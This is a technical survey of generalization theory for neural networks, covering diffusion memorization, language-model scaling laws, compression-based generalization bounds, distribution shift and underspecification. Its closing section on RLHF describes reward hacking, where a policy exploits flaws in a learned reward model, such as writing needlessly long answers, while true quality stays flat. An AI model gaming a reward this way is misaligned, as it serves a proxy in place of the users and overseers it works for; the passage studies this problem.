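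The patterns that a network learns first suit photographs. Slow memorization does not explain this, and Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute it to the network's architecture. They found that a trained network removes noise by breaking an image into wave-like patterns that follow the image's contours and fill its uniform areas, then shrinking the weak patterns. Networks trained on artificial images used such patterns even where others would have worked better, which suggests that the preference comes from the network and not only from the data. *What Architectural Inductive Bias Makes Diffusion Models Succeed?* proves that memorization is harder when each unit of a network receives only a few inputs, as in convolutional networks, than when it receives all of them.

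The third explanation is low effective dimension. Where noise removal works well, few patterns remain after the shrinking, so the possible clean images lie close to a low-dimensional surface. But low dimension does not seem to be enough. Hunt and colleagues cite many experiments in which models that use the exact score of the training set fail to generalize on realistic images. If low dimension were sufficient, these models should generalize.

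Structure other than low dimensionality can also reduce the amount of data a model needs. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) studies grammars that build large features out of small local ones. The number of examples a diffusion model needs to learn them grows only polynomially with the dimension of the data. The theory also predicts a sudden change during generation, which experiments on images and text confirmed. These experiments support the idea that natural data have such a hierarchy, but they don't establish how many photographs a model needs.

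### An information threshold for memorization

In July 2026 Hunt and colleagues gave an exact condition for the transition in a model that needs no training. The model computes each pixel from only part of the noisy image, such as a square patch around that pixel. It calculates the probability that each training image was the source of the patch, then sets the pixel to the average of the corresponding training pixels, weighted by these probabilities. If only one training image is a plausible source, the model copies that image's pixel. If many are plausible, it blends their pixels, and different parts of the picture can draw on different images.

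Identifying one of n training images takes ln n nats of information. Hunt and colleagues prove that, for large training sets and high-dimensional patches, the model memorizes if

I ≥ ln n,

and generalizes otherwise. Here I is the mutual information between the patch and the original image, or how much seeing the patch reduces uncertainty about the original. For 100,000 images the threshold is 11.5 nats. The amount of data needed to avoid memorization is therefore exponential in the information in one patch, which can be far smaller than the number of pixels. Noise lowers this information, so the model can use large patches when there is much noise but must use smaller ones as the image becomes clearer.

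Avoiding memorization is useful only if the permitted patches are large enough for denoising. In natural photographs, light and dark areas follow nearly the same statistics at every scale. Hunt and colleagues show that if the statistics were exactly the same, larger images would require no more data. With the small departures in real photographs, ln n, where n is the number of images, must grow as the side length raised to a power between about 0.1 and 0.3. If 100,000 images are enough at 80 by 80 pixels and the power is 0.2, doubling the side length raises the requirement to about 550,000 images. If ln n had to grow in proportion to the number of pixels, the requirement would be 10^20 images.

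Both figures concern access to large enough patches without memorization, and neither limits the model's error. The model predicted individual outputs of trained networks well, with r² peaking at about 0.9 after 10 to 30 passes through the training data and then declining. The theory therefore fits early training best, and Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out other effects of architecture and learning dynamics.

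### Scaling laws for language models

A scaling law is a curve fitted to the measured log-loss of many language models. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* lists such laws beside those of Kepler and Boyle, as simple regularities in measurements. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the formula now named after their model Chinchilla:

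loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E estimates the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 245 of the measurements from the colours of points in a published chart and repeated the fit. It found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which Hoffmann's team confirmed. The table compares the two fits. The last three rows are calculated from the formula, and the predicted losses are for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

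| | Original fit | Re-estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter exponent α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| Data exponent β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Remaining loss E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Predicted loss | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Part of it due to limited data | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Extra data needed to halve that part | 11 times | 7 times |

The fits nearly agree on the total loss, but limited data accounts for almost twice as much of it in the original. This changes how much data developers should use. The original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the re-estimate implies about 20, the ratio Hoffmann's team had actually used. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, fitted each model size separately and found data exponents mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. Their curves fit much better, partly because they have many more adjustable numbers. They also warn that leaving out E can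 halve a fitted exponent.

Worst-case theory gives very different exponents. The added term in a finite-class bound falls as n^(−0.5), and the minimax error for arbitrary sequences falls as 1/n. Both fall faster than the measured loss but start far higher. For densities with two derivatives in 3,072 dimensions, the exponent for squared score error is about 0.0013. An exponent of 0.366 would correspond to only seven dimensions. This is only an analogy, because text has no derivatives, but it indicates how much easier the measured problem is than the worst case.

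A scaling law describes average loss, which rare failures barely affect. The re-estimated fit predicts that doubling Chinchilla's training data would lower its loss by about 0.017 nats per token. That is more than a thousand times the increase in loss from dangerous advice in 1% of answers in the earlier example. Even a correct forecast of average loss may therefore not indicate whether a larger model would give such advice.

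### Deriving the exponents

Many theorists trace scaling laws to power laws in text. Common words dominate a short sample of text, and ever rarer ones appear as the sample grows. If a model learns frequent patterns first, the remaining loss can fall as a power of the amount of data. In 2025 Łukasz Dębowski obtained this kind of loss curve from word frequencies in a simple model of text, though it is unclear whether that model captures dependencies between distant words.

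Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the data exponent from two measured properties of a text collection:

1. The correlation between tokens that are k positions apart falls roughly as k^(−b). With D training tokens, random fluctuations are of order D^(−1/2), so a model can detect correlations only up to a distance of about D^(1/(2b)).
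2. Uncertainty about the next token falls toward its limit as k^(−g) when the model can use the previous k tokens.
3. If the model quickly learns to use all the tokens within the detectable distance, its excess loss is the uncertainty that remains at that distance, which falls as D^(−g/(2b)).

The predicted exponent is 0.185 ± 0.013 for TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 0.141 ± 0.025 for Wikipedia articles. Cagnetta and colleagues then trained small transformers on both datasets. The 95% intervals for the measured exponents overlapped the predictions in fits to up to 10 of the first 12 points for TinyStories, and to all 8 points for Wikipedia.

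This is a good match for a formula with no adjustable numbers. The prediction isn't fully independent, because Cagnetta and colleagues estimated g from the losses of trained models, although different architectures gave consistent values. The experiments tested dependencies over only a few tens of tokens, while leading models can use over 100,000. The predicted exponents are much lower than Chinchilla's. The text collections differ, and Cagnetta and colleagues' rescaled curves do not subtract a remaining loss, which may account for part of the gap.

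A scaling law can arise even when the data contain no power laws. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random walks through a network of about 8,000 points whose connections followed no power law. The loss fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.75. Counting the observed steps would give an exponent of 1. They also trained transformers on simplified imitations of English, the simplest of which preserved only the frequencies of adjacent token pairs. The data exponent was near 0.5 for all of them, which is hard to explain if the detailed statistics of text determine the exponent.

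Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the exponents for both parameters and data are always about 1/3. They derive the data exponent from softmax, the function that converts a network's outputs into probabilities. As predictions approach certainty, softmax shrinks the training gradients, so each further improvement takes more steps. Developers usually go through pretraining data about once, so more steps require more data. On this account, the statistics of text change the coefficients A and B but not the exponents.

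Liu and Gore's formula fits the loss of three model families well, including Hoffmann's. But in their main fits they set the exponents to 1/3 in advance and left out some runs with too little training, so the fits show only that 1/3 is compatible with the data. The two theories may also describe different limits, since Cagnetta and colleagues trained models long enough for data to be the constraint, whereas Liu and Gore think the number of steps limits pretraining. If Liu and Gore are right, developers could lower the loss further by reusing text, provided it is good and varied enough.

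### Extrapolating a fitted curve

Developers use scaling laws to forecast how models larger than any they have trained will perform. Unlike a generalization bound, which has a stated probability of failure, these forecasts have uncertainty ranges that are valid only if the fitted formula continues to hold. *Skaling* (2026) tests the Chinchilla formula on a family of models called Farseer. The formula's prediction error was about three times as large far outside the range of the fitted models as within it. Fitting the formula to a smaller, L-shaped selection of models made the error far outside the range four times larger still. A newer formula reduced that error to about a sixth, but was hardly better than the Chinchilla formula when both were fitted to the full selection.

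The choice of training runs can matter as much as the formula. If parameters and tokens grow together in every run, their effects are hard to separate. In an experiment on Wikipedia text, *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports a coefficient A of 4.26 million from such runs and 239 from runs with more varied tokens-per-parameter ratios.

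Another common method estimates the best model size without fitting the whole formula. For each computing budget, developers train models of several sizes, fit a parabola to their losses, and take its lowest point as the best size. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) finds that this method is systematically biased. The Chinchilla formula gives a curve that is only approximately a parabola near its minimum, so the estimated best size can be wrong even when the formula is exactly right and the measurements have no noise.

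## Generalization bounds computed for real language models

Since 2023, researchers have computed several generalization bounds for language models that are better than the score of random guessing. Most of these bounds depend on how much the trained model can be compressed, and most apply to the compressed model rather than the original.

### A penalty for description length

A compression bound reduces the finite-class penalty by giving larger shares of the permitted failure probability δ to models with shorter descriptions.

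To set the shares, we fix a code that assigns each model h a string of L(h) bits, such that no string is the beginning of another. A long sequence of fair coin flips, written as bits, begins with the string for h with probability 2^(−L(h)). The sequence can begin with at most one model's string, so these probabilities add up to at most 1 over all models.

We can therefore allow model h a failure probability of δ × 2^(−L(h)), and by the union bound the total is at most δ. Using this share in place of δ in the bound for a single fixed model, and multiplying the square root by the width Δ of the range of possible losses, gives the compression bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

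population risk ≤ training loss + Δ √( (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

The bound depends on the length of the chosen model's description, not on how many other models training could have returned. The description must include everything chosen using the data, but it can leave out anything the analyst fixed before seeing the data, including the network's architecture, its random starting weights and the decompression program.

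If a compressed model takes up 10 kilobytes, or 80,000 bits, and the training set has ten million documents, the added term is about one bit per token, using the range of nearly 19 bits from the earlier example. The term was more than 400 bits per token for the model with a billion 16-bit parameters.

The compression bound is a special case of PAC-Bayes theory, in which the analyst fixes a prior distribution P over models in advance and training returns a posterior distribution Q. The KL divergence of Q from P replaces L(h) ln 2, and the bound limits the average risk of models drawn from Q. If Q puts all its probability on one model h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), which is L(h) ln 2 when P(h) = 2^(−L(h)).

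### Whole documents as examples

Lotfi and colleagues computed the first such bounds for language models in 2023, counting each document as one example. This gave them only millions of examples, so they had to reduce GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, from roughly 250 megabytes to a file measured in kilobytes. Compressing a trained network that far would ruin it, so they trained a compressible one from the start. They kept the random starting weights fixed and trained only a short list of numbers, which a fixed random projection converted into changes to the weights across the network. They then rounded each number to one of a few values and compressed the result.

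The best bound for GPT-2 small was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. Compressed versions of larger GPT-2 models had slightly better bounds, as low as 11.95. Raising 2 to the loss in bits gives the perplexity, which is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain. The bound of 12.12 bits corresponds to a perplexity of about 4,450, and random guessing to about 50,000.

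Much of this poor result comes from the model rather than from a loose bound. The compressed model's loss on validation text was 10.53 bits, only 1.6 bits below its guarantee. GPT-2 small trained in the ordinary way had a loss of 4.35 bits, but its bound was a vacuous 70.76 bits. The compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text, and the bound guaranteed only that its single best guess would be wrong at most 96.4% of the time.

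The bound applies to this compressed model after smoothing, which mixes a small share of the uniform distribution into each prediction. It limits the average log-loss per token on new documents from the same source as OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. A file measured in kilobytes can't store nine billion tokens of training text, so the model must have beaten random guessing by learning regularities. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, the bounds got worse, which suggests that some of these regularities concern word order.

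### Tokens as examples

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts individual tokens as examples instead of documents. A text collection has far more tokens than documents, so the same penalty allows a much longer description of the model. But tokens in a document depend on each other, and Hoeffding's inequality requires independent examples.

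A martingale argument gets around this. Fix a model and read the training text one token at a time. At each position the context is known but the next token is still random. Take the model's expected loss on that token and subtract its actual loss. Given everything read so far, this difference is zero on average. The running total of the differences therefore behaves like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, where the stakes may depend on earlier rounds but no round favors either side. Mathematicians call such a total a martingale. Azuma's inequality limits how far it can drift from zero, with the same kind of formula as Hoeffding's inequality. Dividing δ among the models as before gives, for m training tokens,

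expected next-token loss, averaged over the training contexts ≤ training loss + Δ √( (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ).

The left side keeps every training context and redraws only the token that follows it. The contexts must stay fixed because the differences have mean zero only given the context, and the argument does not limit how unrepresentative the contexts are. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an author writes in English or French, and the author writes a single text of a billion tokens. If the text is in English, a model trained on it may predict English well and French no better than chance. The martingale bound still holds with m equal to a billion. A guarantee for texts by other authors who choose their language the same way would have to count the whole text as one example.

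Lotfi and colleagues argue that the bound still requires generalization, because many different tokens can follow most contexts. The next-token predictions of Meta's LLaMA2-7B remained quite uncertain even after hundreds of tokens of context. The researchers also estimated the left side of the bound for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found a 97.9% correlation with the models' accuracy on other tasks. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the models differ mainly in size, and almost any measure that improves with size would correlate strongly with accuracy. Fixed contexts suit some uses. Biologists who design antibodies, for example, often start from known sequences and look for promising changes.

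The table compares the best document-level bound for GPT-2 small with token-level bounds for models that Lotfi and colleagues only quantized, storing each trained weight with fewer bits. Random guessing scores 15.62 bits for GPT-2 and 14.97 for LLaMA2, which has a smaller vocabulary.

| Model that the bound covers | One example is | Bound (bits per token) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, trained in compressible form | a document | 12.12 | 4,450 |
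| GPT-2 small, quantized | a token | 7.61 | 195 |
| LLaMA2-7B at 2 bits per weight | a token | 4.28 | 19 |
| LLaMA2-13B at 2 bits per weight | a token | 4.51 | 23 |
| LLaMA2-70B at 2 bits per weight | a token | 6.39 | 84 |

Unlike the compressed GPT-2 of 2023, the quantized models write good text. The LLaMA2 bounds use Amber, a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. At 2 bits per weight, the 7B and 70B models take about 14 and 140 billion bits to describe. If losses range over 18 bits, the bounds add about 1.1 and 3.6 bits per token to the training losses. The largest model therefore has the worst bound, although larger models generally had lower training losses. Lotfi and colleagues did not know what text Meta had trained the models on, but this does not affect the bounds because the descriptions include all the weights.

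Versions of LLaMA2 fine-tuned for conversation had worse bounds than the base models. Most users would still prefer them as assistants, so a model with a better bound on web text is not necessarily a better assistant.

To interpret quantized GPT-2's bound of about 7.6 bits, Lotfi and colleagues computed the same kind of bound for Markov chains, which predict each token from the frequencies of short token sequences. The best Markov chain used only the previous token, and its bound was 10.5 bits. Using the previous two tokens raised the bound to 15.3 bits because the frequency table became so much longer. Quantized GPT-2 must therefore have learned patterns that such tables can't store as compactly.

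Compression affects some of a model's knowledge more than the rest. In another experiment, Lotfi and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on number sequences, some that followed simple rules and others that were random. As they stored the weights using fewer distinct values, the models lost the random sequences much sooner. A heavily compressed model may likewise lose isolated facts while keeping its grammar, so its average loss could be a poor guide to how often it states falsehoods.

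### A bound with four added terms

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* improves the token-level bound by using how much the losses actually vary. Azuma's inequality has to assume that every loss could fall anywhere in its range of 18 or 19 bits, but most losses are much closer to what the model expects. Let N be the number of parameters, b the bits used to store each one, D the number of training tokens and V the vocabulary size. Define

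C = b ln 2 × N/D,

the length of the model's description in nats per training token (a tiny term for δ is left out here). With probability at least 1 − δ, the smoothed and quantized model satisfies

expected next-token loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + S√C + √(2C) + quantization gap.

The training loss on the right is the original model's, and S measures how much the losses vary around the level the model predicts. The main term is now proportional to C instead of √C, which helps when C is well below 1.

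The paper works through an example with a vocabulary of 50,000, 3 bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio recommended by the Chinchilla scaling law. C is then about 1/9.

| Added term | Source | Size (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| C ln V | parameters per token, multiplied by the loss of random guessing | 1.2 |
| S√C | loss variation, with S about 0.1 | 0.03 |
| √(2C) | cost of smoothing | 0.5 |
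| Quantization gap | rise in training loss from storing fewer bits | 0.1 |

The sum is about 1.8 nats. The original model's training loss is about 2 nats, so the bound guarantees a loss of at most 3.8 nats, compared with nearly 11 for random guessing. Under the same assumptions and with a uniform share of one tenth, the Azuma version would add about 3 nats instead of 1.8.

The model's perplexity on its training text is 7, meaning it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7 equally likely tokens. The bound guarantees a perplexity of at most 45 on redrawn tokens, compared with 50,000 for random guessing. This shows that the model learned something, but its perplexity on redrawn tokens could still be six times its perplexity on the training text. That gap of 1.8 nats is about a hundred times the 0.017 nats by which doubling Chinchilla's training data is predicted to lower its loss. The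 bound is therefore too loose to show which of two good models is better, let alone rule out a rare failure.

The bounds computed for real models are somewhat looser than this example. They cover Pythia models of up to several billion parameters, quantized to 4 bits per parameter. Pythia is a model family with public training data and checkpoints. The measured loss variation fell with model size, but toward 0.27 instead of 0.1. For a model with a billion parameters, the first three terms add up to about 2.2 nats, which multiplies the perplexity by nearly nine before the quantization gap is included.

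The title's claim that larger models provably generalize better depends on the smaller terms, loss variation and the quantization gap, which both shrank as the models grew. The two largest terms stay constant if developers keep bits per parameter and tokens per parameter fixed. Increasing tokens per parameter would lower the bound much more than enlarging the model. With 200 tokens per parameter instead of 20 and the rest of the example unchanged, the four terms would add up to less than 0.4 nats.

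### Descriptions that do not grow with parameter count

A quantized model's description grows in proportion to its number of parameters, even if training has put little information into them. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* also estimates the information in the Pythia models from their training curves. This estimate grew only about as fast as the square root of the parameter count, which would make the generalization gap shrink with scale. But Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Requential Coding* that nobody can decode a model from this estimate. It is the size of a code for the training data and model together, minus the compressed size of the data, and this difference does not provide a code for the model alone.

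Qiu and colleagues construct a valid code by distillation, in which one model (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the teacher). At each training step, the student generates a numbered series of candidate batches of text, using random numbers from a known seed. A selection rule picks one so that the chosen batch has the same distribution as the teacher's text, and the code records only that batch's number. If the student and teacher almost agree, the rule usually picks one of the first few candidates, so the number takes few bits. On average, the number of bits needed is close to the KL divergence between the two models. Anyone who has the list of numbers can repeat the student's training without access to the teacher or the original data.

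For language models trained at the Chinchilla ratio, the code takes about one bit per parameter. In the example above, using one bit per parameter instead of three would reduce the first three terms from about 1.7 nats to about 0.7. Qiu and colleagues report the best bounds so far for models with a billion parameters. Their bounds are tighter than those based on 4-bit quantization, even assuming that quantization does no damage, and they improve as models grow.

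The bound covers the distilled student, whose loss was close but not equal to the teacher's. Qiu and colleagues also calculated the code's length without producing the code. The number of candidates needed at one step grows as 2 to the power of the KL divergence in bits, so a step with a divergence of 100 bits would take about 10^30 candidates. They argue that the actual length would almost always be close to the calculated one, and that splitting batches into smaller blocks makes encoding faster but the code longer.

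### Bounds for fine-tuned models

If the base model is fixed in advance, a description of a fine-tuned model only has to record the changes. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) applies this idea to models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and programming. The loss is whether the answer is wrong, which is much closer to what users care about than log-loss on web text.

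The reward depends on the model's random choice of tokens as well as on the prompt. Zhu and colleagues draw this randomness separately. They add a certain kind of random noise to the model's score for each token and pick the token with the highest total, which gives each token the same probability as in ordinary sampling. An answer is then a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the model, so the usual proof works for random prompts and random noise.

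To get a short description, they trained a teacher with standard methods, starting from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. They then trained a student to imitate the teacher by adjusting only 3,984 numbers, and rounded each number to one of five levels. The resulting updates were 3,426 to 7,987 bits long, less than a kilobyte, and on average about 14,800 times smaller than the teachers' updates. The students kept 84–97% of the teachers' accuracy.

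The guaranteed accuracy was 6–11 percentage points below the students' measured accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. In mathematics, the update takes 7,726 bits and there were 456,285 training prompts. The formula subtracts 7.7 points for the length of the update, 1.0 for the randomness of the answers, and 2.2 because Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on a sample of only 4,096 prompts. They also give a version for fresh prompts with checkable answers that doesn't depend on the length of the update. With 4,096 fresh prompts, it would subtract only about 2.4 points in total.

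These bounds hold with 95% confidence for the quantized student's average accuracy on new prompts from the same distribution, with the same sampling settings. They do not cover the teacher. The guaranteed accuracies were 9 to 51 points above the base model's measured accuracy, but some of that gain may come from learning the required answer format. In the database task, for instance, the checker accepts a query only inside particular tags.

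In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) shrink the update much further. They study models that judge whether another model's answer to a prompt is safe. In one of their examples, the update to an eight-billion-parameter judge consists of one number for each of its 32 layers. Each number is −1, 0 or 1 times a shared scale, and the whole update takes 80 bits.

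They also use a sharper PAC-Bayes inequality, which takes into account that an error rate near zero varies less from sample to sample than one near 50%. With an 80-bit update, 10,000 labeled examples and a training error of 10%, it would guarantee an error of at most about 14% at 95% confidence, compared with about 16% for the simpler compression bound. Across five judges and four benchmarks, the tightness of the guarantees depended more on the length of the update than on the size of the base model.

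The bound limits how often the judge disagrees with the labels, or how far its stated probabilities are from those labels, on new prompts and answers from one fixed source. A developer who changes the monitored model, its system prompt, its sampling settings or the kinds of prompts it receives has to compute the bound again. The bound does not limit how often the monitored model gives unsafe answers.

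Unlike the LLaMA2 bounds, bounds that count only the update require the base model to be independent of the examples used to compute the bound, as Lamb and colleagues state. Zhu and colleagues took many of their prompts from public collections, such as NuminaMath and the general-knowledge test MMLU. If Qwen3.5-4B's pretraining data included these questions, the base model already contains information about the sample that the short update does not include, and the proof no longer applies.

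A prompt can be an even shorter update. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* sets each prompt's share of δ by the probability a language model gives it, so naturally worded prompts have short descriptions. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" took about 25 bits to describe. But with only 160 labeled examples, the bound guaranteed an error of at most 46.8%, while the measured test error was 11.2%. So a short description is not enough for a tight bound without a large sample. As descriptions get shorter, the bound also becomes more like an ordinary test of a model that someone else has already trained.

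### Bounds for unmodified models

Two papers from 2026 try to avoid replacing the model with a compressed one. In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They treat both networks as fixed and choose only which part of the dictionary to allow, which makes the penalty smaller because there are fewer possible choices.

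The bound for Google's Gemma-2B is 13.60 bits per token, compared with 17.97 for random guessing. For GPT-2 small, the bound is 14.84, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. The Gemma bound applies to the model with its weights unchanged but its predictions mixed half and half with a uniform guess. It covers the average log-loss on 32-token passages drawn at random from a collection of web text.

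Of the 13.60 bits, 6.49 are the penalty for choosing 15,985 of the dictionary's 16,384 features. This is equivalent to choosing which 399 to leave out, and there are far fewer ways to do that than the paper's approximation implies. A better approximation would reduce the penalty to about 2.2 bits. The penalty would vanish if the whole dictionary were allowed, so it is a poor measure of how complicated Gemma is. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the fixed model gives a tighter result, which from their figures would bound the loss at about 7 bits. They prefer their own bound because they want to connect generalization with the model's internal features, but a penalty for leaving out 2% of a dictionary is weak support for that connection.

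In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) bound a model's population risk using a simpler surrogate model. They first train a surrogate that has a good bound of its own, for instance because it compresses well. Then they compare the two models' outputs on examples that the original model did not see in training. The original model's population risk is at most the surrogate's bound plus an upper limit on the two models' disagreement. For many losses, the comparison does not require labeled examples.

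The test of this method used GPT-2 to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, not to generate text. The loss, a smoothed prediction error, could not exceed 0.18. GPT-2's test loss was 0.010 and the bound was 0.152, of which 0.052 came from the surrogate and 0.100 from the disagreement. For DistilBERT, a smaller model, the test loss was 0.012 and the bound was 0.059. The method also gives an upper limit on how much quantization can change a classifier's error rate. This limit was about two percentage points for some 4-bit versions of the two review classifiers. A similar limit for text generation would help connect the LLaMA2 and Pythia bounds to the unquantized models.

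The method is most useful when examples are plentiful but labels are hard to get. In next-token prediction, labels are easy to get because any new text already contains them. The bound for log-loss also requires labeled examples that the original model has not seen, which a developer could use to measure that model's loss directly.

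## How deployment departs from the assumptions of the theorems

A bound for LLaMA2 or Pythia limits the average log-loss on text from one fixed source. People use language models to answer questions, write software and operate other programs, usually after further training with other objectives and on inputs not drawn from that source. Each of these differences breaks an assumption of the theorems, and some matter much more than others.

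### A bound for a changed distribution

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution that supplied a model's training or test data and the one the model meets in use. The best-known bound for it comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers classifiers that give yes-or-no answers. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from the email of one group of users (the source) and then has to work for a new user (the target). Every classifier in the class satisfies

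target error ≤ source error + divergence + λ.

- The source error is the classifier's error rate on the source distribution.
- The divergence measures how differently the inputs are distributed, as far as the class can detect. Any two classifiers in the class disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs. The divergence is the largest difference between these two shares, over all pairs of classifiers.
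- λ is the lowest total of source error and target error that any single classifier in the class achieves. It is large if no classifier suits both domains.

The proof compares the trained classifier with a second one, the classifier that achieves λ. The trained classifier's target error is at most the second classifier's target error plus the share of target inputs on which the two disagree. That share is at most the share of source inputs on which they disagree plus the divergence. Their disagreement on the source is at most the sum of their source errors, and combining these inequalities gives the bound.

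A developer can estimate the source error from labeled source data alone. Estimating the divergence also requires inputs from the target, but not their labels. Estimating λ requires labeled target data, because λ includes an error rate on the target. A developer with no data from the new domain can therefore estimate only one of the three terms.

The bound can be useless even when unlabeled inputs show no difference between users. Suppose the new user gets the same kinds of email as everyone else but disagrees with them about every message's spam label. The divergence is zero, but any classifier's two error rates add up to 1, so λ is 1. A milder version happens to language models when the world changes. After an election changes a country's government, people ask who governs it in the same words as before, but the correct answer is different.

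The divergence is also hard to estimate for a rich class. Estimating it from m unlabeled inputs per domain, for a class of VC dimension d, adds a term of 4√((2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m) to the bound. With a million inputs per domain, a VC dimension of 1,000 and δ = 0.01, this term is 0.68, and large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions. The true divergence may be large too. If the class contains one classifier that flags chat messages and another that flags nothing, the two disagree only on chat messages, so the divergence between web pages and chat is close to 1.

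Some methods train a network to ignore whatever distinguishes the two domains, which makes the divergence small. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives a lower bound on λ for all methods of this kind. Spam filtering illustrates why such a bound must exist. If 10% of source email and 60% of target email is spam, a filter that ignores every difference between the domains flags the same share of each, so its error rates on the two domains add up to at least 50 percentage points.

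### Equal loss, different behavior

Two models can have the same average loss on the same distribution and behave very differently on inputs that the distribution rarely or never produces. *Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with transformers trained on strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's. The researchers gave the models prompts that already had an a after a b, such as "abaa", and checked whether the completed strings still had equal numbers of both letters.

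The training distribution gives such prompts probability zero, so how a model completes them does not affect the loss. Models trained in the ordinary way still matched the numbers in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 runs. Reizinger and colleagues also trained models with an extra objective that encouraged or discouraged this behavior. All the models reached the same minimal test loss, but they matched the numbers at widely different rates.

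Prompts in real use rarely have probability exactly zero, so Reizinger and colleagues also prove a version for rare prompts. It concerns in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In a simplified model of text, they take a distribution that has this ability and swap the probabilities of the two most probable answers after certain long prompts. The altered distribution gives the wrong answer to these prompts, but they are so improbable that the KL divergence between the two distributions can be arbitrarily small. The example is constructed, and trained language models do learn in context. Reizinger and colleagues attribute that to inductive biases, the tendencies of an architecture and training method to produce some solutions rather than others, which a bound on the loss does not capture.

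D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that ordinary training also produces such differences by chance. They call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Early case numbers can be used to estimate how fast infections grow, which depends on the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. If people infect others at a rate of 0.3 per day and stay infectious for 10 days, infections grow at a rate of about 0.2 per day. A transmission rate of 1.2 per day and an infectious period of one day give the same growth. Both models fit the early data, but in the standard equations infections peak at about 30% of the population in the first and 1.5% in the second.

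D'Amour and colleagues then trained several kinds of neural network many times, changing only random choices such as the starting weights.

| Models | Standard test | Different conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers | Accuracy 75.9%, standard deviation 0.1 points | Pixelated images: 19.7%, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| 30 BiT image classifiers | Accuracy 86.2%, standard deviation 0.1 points | Altered contrast: 46.2%, standard deviation 1.9 points |
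| 100 BERT models that resolve pronouns | Accuracy 96.0% to 96.5% | Correlation between the model's gender associations and real employment figures: 0.26 to 0.51 |

The BERT test used sentences whose wording settles which person a pronoun refers to. Some models relied much more than others on whether women commonly hold the occupation in the sentence. Among the image classifiers, performance on the standard test barely predicted performance on the corrupted images. The problem persisted even in the BiT models, which developers had pretrained on 300 million images. All of these models are small and old by 2026 standards, so the differences may not be the same size in current systems. The logical point still holds, because a guarantee about average loss applies equally to every model in such a group.

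### Optimizing a learned reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict them. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A sample-complexity theorem can bound the reward model's average error on new answers from the distribution that supplied the comparisons, but this bound alone does not limit how badly the resulting language model behaves.

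Suppose a reward model scores answers from 0 to 1 and is exactly right, except that it gives 1 to a worthless kind of answer that the original policy produces once in a million times. Its average error on the original policy's answers is one in a million. If no other answer scores above 0.9, a policy that maximizes the score will produce only worthless answers. That policy's regret, the shortfall from the best achievable true reward, is up to 0.9. The average error was small only because the original policy rarely produced these answers, but optimization makes them common.

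The damage depends on how far the new policy moves from the old one. Best-of-N sampling would find a worthless answer about 0.1% of the time with N = 1,000, and almost always with N = 10 million. In general, best-of-N makes no answer more than N times as probable as before, so it raises the reward model's average error at most N-fold. A low average error therefore gives a guarantee for a policy that stays close enough to the original.

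*From Approximation to Emergence* gives the example of a reward model that has learned to treat length as a sign of quality, so the policy writes needlessly long answers. *Better Call Reward* (2026) measured something similar in a legal reasoning model, using a reward based on surface features of the text. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the smoothed reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while a measure of true reward stayed near zero. Answers grew by an average of 87 words, and many reached the length limit.

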